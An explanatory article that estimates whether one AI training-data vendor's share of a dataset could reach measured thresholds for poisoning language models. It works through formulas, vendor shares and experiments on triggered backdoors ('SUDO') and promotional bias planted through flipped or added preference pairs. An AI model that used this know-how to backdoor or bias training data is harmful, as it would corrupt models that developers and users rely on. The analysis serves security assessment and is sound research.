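# How One Vendor's Share of AI Training Data Compares with Known Poisoning Thresholds

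## What is being compared

Data poisoning means deliberately putting bad examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Attackers have several ways to do this to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers do not write all of their own training data. Much of the text comes from the public web, and much of the human judgement comes from vendors, outside companies that recruit people and sell developers their labels, written answers or graded tasks. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that one vendor, Mercor, works with tens of thousands of experts in fields from medicine to wine.

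A vendor of training data could deliver poisoned work, and so could anyone who had compromised the vendor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) named external contractors as a possible route for an attack, but said its practicality is less well studied than that of poisoning web pages. Researchers have instead measured the threshold, which is the percentage or number of poisoned items at which a model picks up the attacker's behaviour. Whether one vendor could reach that threshold depends on how much of the data it supplies, at which stage of training, and how much of its own output would have to be poisoned.

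### The training stages and what a vendor can supply

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, was trained on 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). People writing by hand could supply only a small part of a corpus that size, since a million answers of 500 tokens each would make up less than 0.01% of it. But companies can sell text in bulk. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both list private third-party datasets among their sources without naming the suppliers.

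Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and human data have far more influence there relative to their volume. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that a person wrote or approved. Training raises the probability of the supplied answer word by word, so whoever writes a demonstration chooses the exact words that the model learns to produce. Alice Chiao, a physician whom Gold interviewed, asks a model questions based on cases from her own practice and writes a safer answer where its reply might mislead a patient. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data of this general kind, some of it with experienced professionals, but does not say how much or for which stage of training. A large SFT dataset does not necessarily mean a large order for a vendor. For example, the instruction-following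 version of Olmo 3 used about 2.2 million examples, which drew on the output of OpenAI's models.

Preference training traditionally comes next. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. In its notice on model training, Anthropic describes human reviewers who judge several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. A vendor can supply those judgements, and often the prompts as well. Workers at the vendor Surge AI wrote prompts and answers for this phase of Claude's training, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*.

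The developer can use the pairs in two ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) classically starts by training a reward model, a separate model that learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that SFT produced. The vendor's people never see these new answers, so their judgements reach the language model only through the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

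Some preference pairs are produced without human labelers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that of the 260,000 pairs used in Olmo 3's DPO stage, a fixed heuristic produced 125,000, a GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations built from synthetic context and model self-talk. A vendor of human labels would have had next to no share of that dataset, regardless of its sales elsewhere.

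The newest stage is reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a maths question or a program to write, and a rule-based checker compares each result with a reference answer or runs it against tests. Training then favours the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues point out in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that this stage uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to flip. An attacker can still poison the tasks. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour through poisoned tasks alone, without altering the checker. Vendors now build tasks, simulated environments and checkers, as demand has moved towards these from simple labelling, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the Chinese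 and American data industry.

Developers vary this sequence. Olmo 3 and an earlier open model, Tülu 3, went through SFT, DPO and checked tasks in that order, but developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Commercial developers also rarely go through RLHF just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they continually revise preference data and reward models. A vendor's share therefore applies to one dataset in one round of training, and a statement such as "Vendor X supplies 30% of the data" is usable only if it specifies both.

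### A flipped preference pair

Suppose a prompt asks how to get into a locked car that belongs to someone else. Answer A declines and suggests calling the owner. Answer B explains how to do it. An honest annotator marks A as better, and a malicious one marks B. The malicious annotator changes only the mark, not the text of the prompt or the answers.

The effect on a reward model follows from the quantity that its training makes as small as possible, which for each pair is

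−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expression shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Training pushes A's score above B's if the mark is honest and does the reverse if it is flipped. DPO uses an expression of the same form but replaces the scores with changes in the language model's own probabilities.

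One flipped pair among many thousands has little effect. The effect of a large number depends on what they have in common. If the attacker flips marks on ordinary prompts of this kind, the model may become more willing to help with break-ins in general. This is a behaviour shift, a change in the model's ordinary answers that needs no secret signal. If the attacker flips marks only on prompts that end in a chosen word, the model may learn to comply when that word appears and to decline otherwise. This is a backdoor, and the chosen word is its trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers do not know the trigger.

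Rando and Tramèr (2023) used this construction in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They took a public set of Anthropic's preference pairs, added "SUDO" to some of the prompts and swapped the marks on those pairs. Their imagined attacker is a single annotator who writes the prompt and also ranks the answers, and nobody checks the marks. Real pairs are often less clear-cut than the car example. Sanderson and colleagues print one flipped pair about why people decline a COVID-19 vaccine, where both answers are harmless and either mark could pass for a sincere opinion.

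Experimenters usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test prompts on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If a backdoored model complies with 90 of 100 harmful requests that carry the trigger, its ASR is 90%. The baseline is the model's compliance rate on the same requests without the trigger. A behaviour shift has no trigger to remove, so the poisoned model has to be compared with one trained on clean data. Some experiments use other measures. Rando and Tramèr measured how often the reward model still ranked pairs correctly and how harmful the final answers were. Souly and colleagues, whose main backdoor made a model write gibberish, measured how improbable its text became.

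A poisoning threshold is the lowest rate or count at which a given experiment found that the attack worked. It is specific to that experiment's model, data, training method and target behaviour, and its precision is limited by the gaps between the values tested. Souly and colleagues tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in their main runs. The attack failed with 100 and succeeded with 250, so their threshold is 250, though the real boundary could lie anywhere between the two.

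### From a vendor's share to a required fraction

Take a dataset of N items, of which one vendor supplied a share s. The vendor delivered s × N items. If a fraction f of those deliveries is poisoned, the dataset contains

k = s × f × N

poisoned items. Dividing by N gives the poisoning rate:

p = s × f

The count depends on the size of the dataset, but the rate does not. Both formulas assume that the vendor is the only source of poison. If there are several poisoned sources, each adds its own s × f to the total rate.

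An experiment supplies a threshold, and the useful question is how much of its output the vendor would have to corrupt to reach it. For a rate threshold p* the answer is

f = p* / s

and for a count threshold k* it is

f = k* / (s × N)

If f is above 1, the vendor would have to corrupt more data than it delivered, so it cannot reach the threshold alone. For example, a vendor with a share below 5% cannot reach a 5% threshold.

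A vendor that supplies 30% of a dataset of 1,000,000 preference pairs delivers 300,000 pairs. If poisoning has a rate threshold of 5% of the dataset, the vendor must corrupt 50,000 pairs, or one in six of those it delivers (16.7%). If poisoning has a count threshold of 250 pairs, the vendor must corrupt only one in 1,200 (0.083%). The first requirement is 200 times the second. If the dataset doubles in size and the vendor's share stays at 30%, the vendor must still corrupt 16.7% of its pairs to reach the rate threshold, but only half of the 0.083% to reach the count threshold.

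Both thresholds come from experiments, but in different settings. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of their preference pairs for a backdoor to survive PPO and reach the finished model. Souly and colleagues' threshold was 250 documents in pretraining text, and applying that number to preference pairs is an assumption made for the arithmetic. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the count of poisoned examples, so the choice of formula matters.

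A poisoning percentage also depends on its denominator. Sanderson and colleagues report that poisoning 2% was enough to give an ASR above 90% straight after SFT. That 2% is 90 of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, or 0.37% of all 24,500 examples in the SFT dataset. A vendor's share has to use the same denominator as the threshold, so for this result s is the vendor's share of the refusal examples. A vendor that specialised in safety data could supply most of those examples but only a small part of the full dataset.

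### A vendor, a project or a few annotators

The formulas treat the vendor as a single actor, which is the extreme case. For a whole vendor to be compromised, its management would have to take part, or someone would have to be able to alter its files before delivery. Intrusions do happen. 硅星人Pro reports a leak of 4 terabytes of data at Mercor, after which Meta suspended its work with the company. An intruder who can copy files cannot necessarily change them, but one who could would control the vendor's entire share of the training data.

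Most people at a vendor control much less than its full share of the data. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes how the platforms hire contractors for particular client projects and divide the work into self-contained tasks. A corrupt project manager can therefore affect one project, and a corrupt annotator only their own tasks. In the formulas, s must be the compromised part's share of the dataset. The table uses the same dataset of 1,000,000 pairs and the same vendor with 30% of it, and adds two hypothetical cases, a project of 30,000 pairs and a group of five annotators who label 500 pairs each.

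| Compromised part | Share s | Pairs delivered | f for a 5% threshold | f for a threshold of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vendor | 30% | 300,000 | 16.7% | 0.083% |
| One project | 3% | 30,000 | 167% (out of reach) | 0.83% |
| Five annotators | 0.25% | 2,500 | 2,000% (out of reach) | 10% |

Only the vendor as a whole could poison a model if success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, but five people at the vendor could do it if success depends on the number of poisoned examples. Those five would have to falsify a tenth of their work, which a reviewer would be more likely to notice by checking each person's work than by sampling the vendor's output as a whole.

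### What "trivially feasible" means

A vendor's share makes an attack trivially feasible when the attacker needs no access beyond normal delivery and the required f is small, meaning no larger than the rate at which honest workers make mistakes on the same kind of item. One pair in 1,200 is small by any standard for human labelling, but one in six is a large part of anyone's output, even where honest annotators disagree that often.

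Normal delivery means whatever the contract already requires the vendor to supply. In Rando and Tramèr's set-up, the annotator writes the prompt, so one ordinary item carries both the trigger and the false mark. If the developer writes the prompts and buys only the rankings, the vendor can still flip marks but cannot insert a trigger word of its own. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses, which would hinder a lone annotator but not a compromised vendor that employs both. Normal delivery never includes altering the developer's reward model or training code, and it includes altering the checker for automatically scored tasks only if the vendor sold the checker.

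The term covers only the supply of poisoned data. Even if a vendor could easily supply enough, the attack could still fail because later training removes the behaviour or because a threshold from a small research model does not hold for the developer's model.

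## Estimating how much of the data one vendor supplies

To use the formulas, an outsider needs the vendor's share s and, for a count threshold, the dataset size N. Neither is easy to find for a commercial model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) noted in *HelpSteer2* that most developers, including those who release their models openly, give little detail about their preference data. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a few research papers, some open datasets and press reports about the vendors.

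It is easier to estimate s in two steps:

s = h × v

Here h is the fraction of the dataset's items that the developer bought from human annotators, and v is one vendor's share of those items. Developers sometimes publish h, or enough to work it out, but they seldom publish v. If v is unknown but m vendors supplied the items, the largest vendor supplied at least 1/m of them, so its share of the whole dataset is between h/m and h.

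### Datasets that name their vendors

NVIDIA has released a series of open preference datasets and named the companies that labelled them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the vendor and size of each subset of the 2025 dataset, so v can be calculated exactly.

| Subset | Items | Vendor | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | 46.0% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 4,918 | Scale AI | 12.2% |
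| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | 21.9% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | 19.9% |

Scale AI's annotators labelled 32,413 of the 40,476 items (80.1%), and Translated's annotators labelled the rest. NVIDIA took the prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had 17 language models write the answers, so neither vendor wrote any of the text that the annotators compared.

Scale AI did more of the work on the earlier datasets. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), its annotators rated all 37,120 samples, and the company also wrote about half of the prompts. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 Scale AI annotators rated all 21,362 answers and wrote 5.9% of them, or roughly 1,260, while more than 95% of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Scale AI's share of HelpSteer2 therefore depends on whether ratings or written answers are counted. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024),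 which added preference judgements to the same material, again used Scale AI annotators. For an attack that needs a trigger word in the prompt, the relevant figure is the vendor's share of the prompts, which was small or zero for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

The HelpSteer2 figures also show that a developer may use much less data than a vendor delivers, since NVIDIA and Scale AI together discarded about half of all the annotations before release. An estimate of N based on invoices or contract volumes would therefore have been about twice the real value, although s would stay the same if the filters removed each vendor's work at the same rate.

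### What developers have published about their own models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model line that preceded ChatGPT. It reports that about 40 contractors, some from the freelance marketplace Upwork and some from Scale AI, produced all of the demonstrations and rankings, so h is 100%. The paper does not give the number of contractors from each source or the amount of data each source supplied, but one of the two must have supplied at least half.

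Even N is ambiguous for InstructGPT, because the reward model's training data can be counted in prompts or in pairs of answers. The model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset holds between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The share of prompts that contractors wrote also varied by dataset. They wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set (89%), but only 6,623 of the prompts for the reward model (20%), where most came from OpenAI's customers.

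Anthropic's dataset of the same year, HH-RLHF, contains about 162,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness or harmfulness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 80% of it was collected through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest through Upwork. These marketplaces had less control over the data than a vendor that gathers and delivers it, because Anthropic chose the workers itself and they entered their choices in its own interface. Individual workers had more control than usual, since roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when Anthropic first vetted them, an average of 4% each. Anthropic had also first trained the reward models on other comparisons, taken from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with users' votes as the preference signal,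 according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose.

The largest dataset with a published breakdown is Meta's. *Llama 2* (2023) lists 2,919,326 comparisons for reward modelling. Meta collected 1,418,091 of them (48.6%) and took the rest from open datasets, including more than a million from StackExchange. Meta refers to its annotation platforms and vendors in the plural, so any single vendor supplied less than 48.6% of the comparisons, but it doesn't name them or say how much each supplied. If there were three vendors, which is a guess, the largest supplied at least 16.2%.

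Open datasets also let a vendor's work reach developers that never hired the vendor. Anthropic's comparisons made up 5.7% of the data Meta listed for Llama 2's reward models. If MTurk workers produced 80% of those comparisons, they supplied about 4.6% of the reward models' data without any contract with Meta.

Meta published percentages but no total for Llama 3's human preference data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the data into general English (82.0%), coding (6.9%), reasoning and tools (5.9%) and other languages (5.2%). Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 paper mentions 10 million samples for an earlier Llama 3 release, but that number includes both SFT and preference data, so it is only an upper bound on N. Meta reports that most of the SFT data was model-generated, including more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, and that people wrote only 2.4% of the SFT data in languages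 other than English.

More recent open recipes can work with almost no human labels. For Olmo 3's preference pairs, described earlier, h is near zero. But Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that three commercial developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were still hiring specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors, although they had the strongest models available to do the labelling instead.

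| Dataset | Size (N) | Human part (h) | Share of the largest source (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT rankings (2022) | 33,207 prompts | 100% | 50% to 100% |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | about 162,000 comparisons | 100% | about 80% (a marketplace) |
| Llama 2 reward data (2023) | 2,919,326 comparisons | 48.6%, collected by Meta | below 48.6% |
| HelpSteer2 ratings (2024) | 21,362 answers | 100% | 100% |
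| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | 100% | 80.1% |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | 260,000 pairs | near 0% | near 0% |

The values of s span the full possible range, and most of the variation comes from h. When people do the labelling in these datasets, one source tends to supply most of the labels. However, the sample is small, and it is probably unrepresentative because a research team that needs 40,000 labels has less reason to hire several vendors than a company that needs millions.

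A vendor's headcount is a poor substitute for these figures. More than 6,400 annotators worked on HelpSteer3, and the finished dataset retains an average of about 19 judgements from each. InstructGPT's 40 contractors each ranked the answers to about 830 training prompts. Mercor's tens of thousands of experts could therefore have produced a very large dataset or a fairly small one.

### Items, tokens, training weight and spending

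All the shares so far count items, because poisoning experiments usually report their thresholds that way. Other measures can give quite different shares for the same vendor.

A vendor that supplies long items has a larger share of the tokens than of the items. Meta's own comparisons for Llama 2 were 48.6% of the items but about 65% of the tokens, because they contained long conversations, while many of the open datasets had a single question and answer. In the Llama 3 preference data, coding was 6.9% of the comparisons and 10.8% of the tokens. Which measure better reflects the vendor's influence depends on the training stage. In SFT the model learns from every token of the answer, so a long demonstration counts for more than a short one if the developer weights all tokens equally. A reward model learns only which answer in a pair should score higher, regardless of their length. Items are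 therefore the better unit for preference data, and tokens of the written answers are often better for demonstrations.

Training weight is the measure that matters most for the model, and it is the hardest to find. Suppose each source i supplies nᵢ items and the developer uses each of them eᵢ times. Vendor v's share by weight is then

nᵥeᵥ / Σ nᵢeᵢ

A vendor that supplies 100,000 of a million items has a 10% share. If the developer trains on that vendor's items four times and everyone else's once, the vendor's share by weight is 400,000 out of 1,300,000, or 31%. Meta did something similar for Llama 3, repeating some high-quality sources several times and using only part of others. Meta does not say whether the repeated sources included vendors' work.

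Developers change the weights in other ways too:

- OpenAI averaged InstructGPT's training loss over all the pairs from one prompt. A prompt with 36 pairs therefore counted about as much as one with 6, which makes the 33,207 prompts a better denominator than the number of pairs.
- Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2 on different mixtures. The one for safety took about 90% of its data from safety comparisons, so a vendor that worked only on safety would have had a far larger share there than in the full list.
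- NVIDIA left ties out of reward-model training on HelpSteer3. Translated's annotators gave verdicts near a tie more often than Scale AI's did, so Scale AI's share of the data in actual use was probably above 80.1%.
- For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected up to that point but used only the latest batches for DPO. If a new vendor had supplied all of the last of six equal rounds, it would have had 17% of the reward model's data and up to 100% of the DPO data.

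Llama 3 also shows that a vendor can influence items that do not appear under its name. Meta took prompts from its human annotation work, had the model write between 10 and 30 answers to each, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Those examples went into the SFT data as model-generated answers, but a person had supplied each prompt and the reward model had been trained on people's judgements. Counting only the demonstrations that people wrote would therefore miss this route of influence.

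Outsiders see spending more often than any other measure, but it is the least useful one here because prices per item vary so much. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on human data, paying one vendor $40 million for expert tasks at $200 each and a second vendor $60 million for simple comparisons at $10 each. The first vendor receives 40% of the money but supplies 200,000 of the 6.2 million items, or 3.2%.

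Some of the money buys no training data. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, written after the release of Llama 3.1, describes a shrinking market for human-written instructions at the leading developers but continuing demand for preference data and evaluations. Evaluations test a finished model, so poison in them would not reach the model's weights unless the developer later reused them for training.

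### One vendor for a whole field

A vendor with a small share of a dataset can still supply all of one part of it. In HelpSteer3, Translated supplied 19.9% of the items, including the entire multilingual subset, which covers 13 languages. Scale AI supplied the other 80.1%. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual subset, or about 2,400 items, which is 6% of the full dataset.

In a much larger dataset, one vendor could likewise supply all the data of one kind and still have a small share of the total. If Meta had bought all its non-English preference data for Llama 3 from one vendor, that vendor would have supplied 5.2% of the comparisons. A vendor that supplied all the coding comparisons would have had a 6.9% share. The general English category covers many subjects, so a company that specialised in medicine or tax law could supply all the comparisons in its subject and have a share below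 1%.

Vendors have good commercial reasons to specialise. NVIDIA required its science annotators to have a relevant degree, its code annotators to have worked as software engineers and its multilingual annotators to be fluent. Few companies can find enough people of each kind. More specialised work is therefore more likely to have been done entirely by one vendor.

Which share to use depends on what the attacker wants to change. For a general change in how the model answers, the natural starting point is the vendor's share of the full dataset. If the attacker wants bad advice only on drug interactions, or insecure code only in one programming language, the vendor's share of the data in that field may be more relevant. That comparison works only if the threshold is also a percentage of the data in that field, as Sanderson and colleagues' 2% is a percentage of refusal examples.

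Vendors can also affect a dataset without bad intent. In the parts of HelpSteer3 that Scale AI labelled, annotators tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's annotators more often hedged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train their annotators differently, though easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference. While training Llama 2, Meta found that data from different platforms and vendors led to markedly different model performance.

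### Revenue and who depends on whom

The market for human data has changed quickly since these papers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which had been supplying several of Meta's competitors, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. Meta also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Developers send their vendors unreleased model outputs and other sensitive material, and Meta's rivals did not want a company partly owned by Meta to handle theirs. Google, reportedly the largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale AI that year before it pulled back. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale AI, according to Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus*.

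Competitors took up much of this business. Sacra's *Meta Deal Opens Opportunity for Surge* describes how Surge AI could now present itself as the independent alternative. Surge did so within days, in a statement titled *Data that Speaks for Itself, Independence that Speaks Volumes*. Anthropic was already an important Surge customer. According to Surge's own marketing material, Anthropic compared several labelling platforms before choosing Surge's for its RLHF feedback. This account is consistent with a Tom's Guide report that Surge workers wrote material for Claude's training.

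Mercor grew even faster. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report by The Information on a financial document. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July, *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* (Nieva, 2026) reported that the company was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion. By November it had raised $750 million at that valuation, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

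About 91% of Mercor's revenue in that half-year came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. This figure measures how much Mercor depends on the developers, but a poisoning estimate requires knowing how much a developer depends on Mercor. The two can differ greatly. A start-up that bought $5 million of data, all of it from Mercor, would account for less than 1% of Mercor's half-year revenue. A large developer could be Mercor's biggest customer and still buy most of its data elsewhere.

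Google planned to pay Scale AI $200 million. Sacra estimates Scale AI's 2024 revenue at $1.5 billion, so the payment would have been about 13% of it. Estimating Scale AI's share of Google's data would also require Google's total spending on human data, the prices per item, and the datasets that the work went into.

Revenue can give a very rough estimate of a vendor's total output. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. Assuming they earned an average of $100 an hour, that paid for 4.1 million hours of work. The contractors would have produced about 49 million items at five minutes each, or about 820,000 at five hours each. These totals cover all of Mercor's customers and include its evaluation work, so they are weak evidence about any one developer's dataset.

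Estimates of a vendor's share also go out of date quickly. Sacra cites an assessment that data labelling has low switching costs, and Google's and OpenAI's departures from Scale AI support this. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* reports that AI labs commonly work with several data vendors, and that TBD Labs, the Meta unit training its next models, was using Mercor and Surge even after Meta invested in Scale AI. Using several vendors lowers the share that any one of them can have overall, but it doesn't lower a vendor's share within a field if each vendor handles different fields.

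### One vendor shared by several developers

Mercor's data breach in March 2026 provided more evidence of this overlap than the revenue figures did. An attacker had inserted malware into LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use, and Mercor was among those that ran an infected version, according to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). When Mercor confirmed the incident, Nolan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. A Meta spokesman confirmed the suspension mentioned earlier, while Anthropic declined to comment, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The suspension was still in force in July, 茄子 wrote.

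These reports and Mercor's notice concern stolen or exposed information. A lawsuit described by The Next Web (2026) alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. None of these sources alleges that training data was altered, so the incident is no evidence that anyone has poisoned a model through Mercor.

It does establish that at least three large developers used the same vendor at the same time. Someone able to change Mercor's deliveries might therefore have reached several companies' datasets through one intrusion. They might not have got equally far with each, since Mercor's share could be large at one developer and negligible at another, and the projects may have had separate systems and staff. Foody writes that Mercor's work for AI labs and for other businesses draws on the same network of experts and the same post-training infrastructure, which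 suggests that any separation is incomplete.

### Putting a range on the estimate

For most commercial models, the best available estimate is a range. Suppose a developer is known to use three vendors for its preference data, and its technical papers suggest that people labelled between 20% and 50% of the pairs. The largest vendor's share is then at least 6.7% (a third of 20%) and at most 50%. If the dataset has between 100,000 and 3 million pairs, that vendor supplied between 6,700 and 1.5 million of them.

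For a rate threshold, only the first range matters, and its high end is 7.5 times its low end. A count threshold depends on the number of pairs delivered, and the high estimate of that number is 225 times the low one. Anyone who knows the number of items in the vendor's contract can avoid most of this uncertainty for a count threshold, because the formula needs only the product s × N, not the size of the rest of the dataset.

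The range should be given with its dataset, training round, unit (such as labels or prompts) and field. A vendor that supplied "between 7% and 50% of the labels in the latest preference dataset" might also have written the prompts, and it could have supplied all of the labels in Korean or cardiology. A developer can calculate each share from the data that reached the model if it records the vendor's name with every item and keeps it through filtering and mixing.

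## Thresholds measured for poisoned preference data

For preference data, the poisoning threshold depends heavily on what counts as a successful attack. Some researchers test only how the reward model ranks answers. Others finish training a language model and test it for a backdoor or a change in its ordinary answers. Poisoned pairs that badly corrupt a reward model can leave the finished language model unaffected, so the two outcomes need separate thresholds.

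The models in these experiments are small by current standards, with between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Corrupting the reward model

Rando and Tramèr measured both outcomes in one experiment. They used the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and reported poisoning rates as percentages of that number. The rates would be about a quarter as large if they were percentages of all 162,000 or so comparisons in HH-RLHF, so a 5% threshold would become 1.3%. A vendor's share is therefore comparable with these results only if it is also a percentage of the harmlessness comparisons.

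The researchers poisoned randomly chosen pairs with the "SUDO" trigger, then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter (7B) and 13-billion-parameter (13B) versions of Llama 2. They tested these models on about 2,200 other pairs with the trigger in every prompt. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy with trigger, 7B | Accuracy with trigger, 13B |
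|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,701 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. With only 212 poisoned pairs, both reward models fell below that, so they favoured the harmful answer more often than the safe one when the trigger was present. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned 7B models scored between 74.0% and 74.6%, slightly better than the unpoisoned one. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong. (One passage of the paper equates 212 pairs with 0.05% of the data. Its tables give 0.5%, which agrees with the count of 4,253 pairs at 10%.)

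Most of the damage comes from the first few hundred pairs. For the 7B model, the first 212 lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, and the next 4,000 or so lowered it by only another 15. By that point the reversal is almost complete. A reward model that is normally right about 74% of the time would score 26% if it reversed every judgement when the trigger appeared.

Since 0.5% was the lowest rate tried, the real threshold for the reward model may be lower. A vendor with 30% of the comparisons could reach 0.5% by falsifying 1.7% of its comparisons, or one in 60. To reach 5%, it would have to falsify one in six.

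The attack works without careful preparation. All seven trigger strings the researchers tried worked, including one of a single token. They also simulated an attacker who uses a clean reward model to select the pairs that differ most in harmfulness. At a 3% poisoning rate, this lowered the 7B model's accuracy to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random selection, but at 0.5% random selection did more damage.

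Reward models are also easy to corrupt without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added new preference pairs without changing the existing ones. At least half of the new pairs marked a promotional answer as better than one that people had originally rejected. The rest taught the reward model to avoid mentions of the subject in the wrong tone.

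They added 2,000 pairs to the 44,000 in one helpfulness subset of HH-RLHF, and 3,500 to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit votes. The paper reports these additions as 4.6% and 1% of the original datasets. They make up 4.3% and just under 1% of the enlarged datasets.

The reward models then had to choose between a promotional answer and the answer people had originally preferred, a comparison absent from the training data. They chose the promotional answer 87.8% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 22.2% for clean reward models, and 89.8% of the time on the Reddit data, compared with 64.7%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% to 73%, so a routine test would have missed this attack too.

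### From the reward model to the finished model

Rando and Tramèr next used their poisoned 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B language models with PPO. They collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score how harmful the answers were. In both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared when 5% of the preference pairs, or about 2,127, were poisoned, and it became stronger at 10%. Poisoning a reward model therefore took a tenth as much poisoned data as poisoning the language model trained with it, or possibly less.

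The reward model is corrupted first because it trains directly on the false labels. The trigger word appears only in pairs with flipped labels, so the word predicts the flip perfectly, and a few hundred examples are enough to teach the reward model that rule. The test is also easy because the reward model is given both answers and only has to score the harmful one higher.

In PPO, by contrast, the language model learns only from scores for its own answers. It can earn a reward for a harmful answer to a triggered prompt only if it writes one, and a model that has already learned to give harmless answers rarely does. It also gets few chances, because the trigger appears only in the prompts that the attacker poisoned. (The experiment assumes that the developer reuses the reward model's prompts for PPO.)

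If the model writes a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 20, one pass through 212 poisoned prompts would produce about 11 rewarded harmful answers, and one pass through 2,127 would produce about 106. Training rewards harmless answers on all the other prompts, and the penalty for moving too far from the SFT model discourages large changes.

Rando and Tramèr also found that a higher poisoning rate widened the gap between the reward model's scores for the harmful and the safe answer, which gives PPO a stronger training signal. Ranking accuracy barely reflects this change. The 7B reward model's accuracy was 30.4% at a poisoning rate of 4% and 28.2% at 5%, but only the 5% rate was enough to plant the backdoor in the language model.

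An attack limited to one topic can work with less than 5% of the data poisoned. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, 3%, or roughly 1,276 pairs, was enough to put the backdoor in the finished model, but it had limited effect on other harmful subjects. A second pass of PPO also made the general attack work at 3%, though less well than at 5%.

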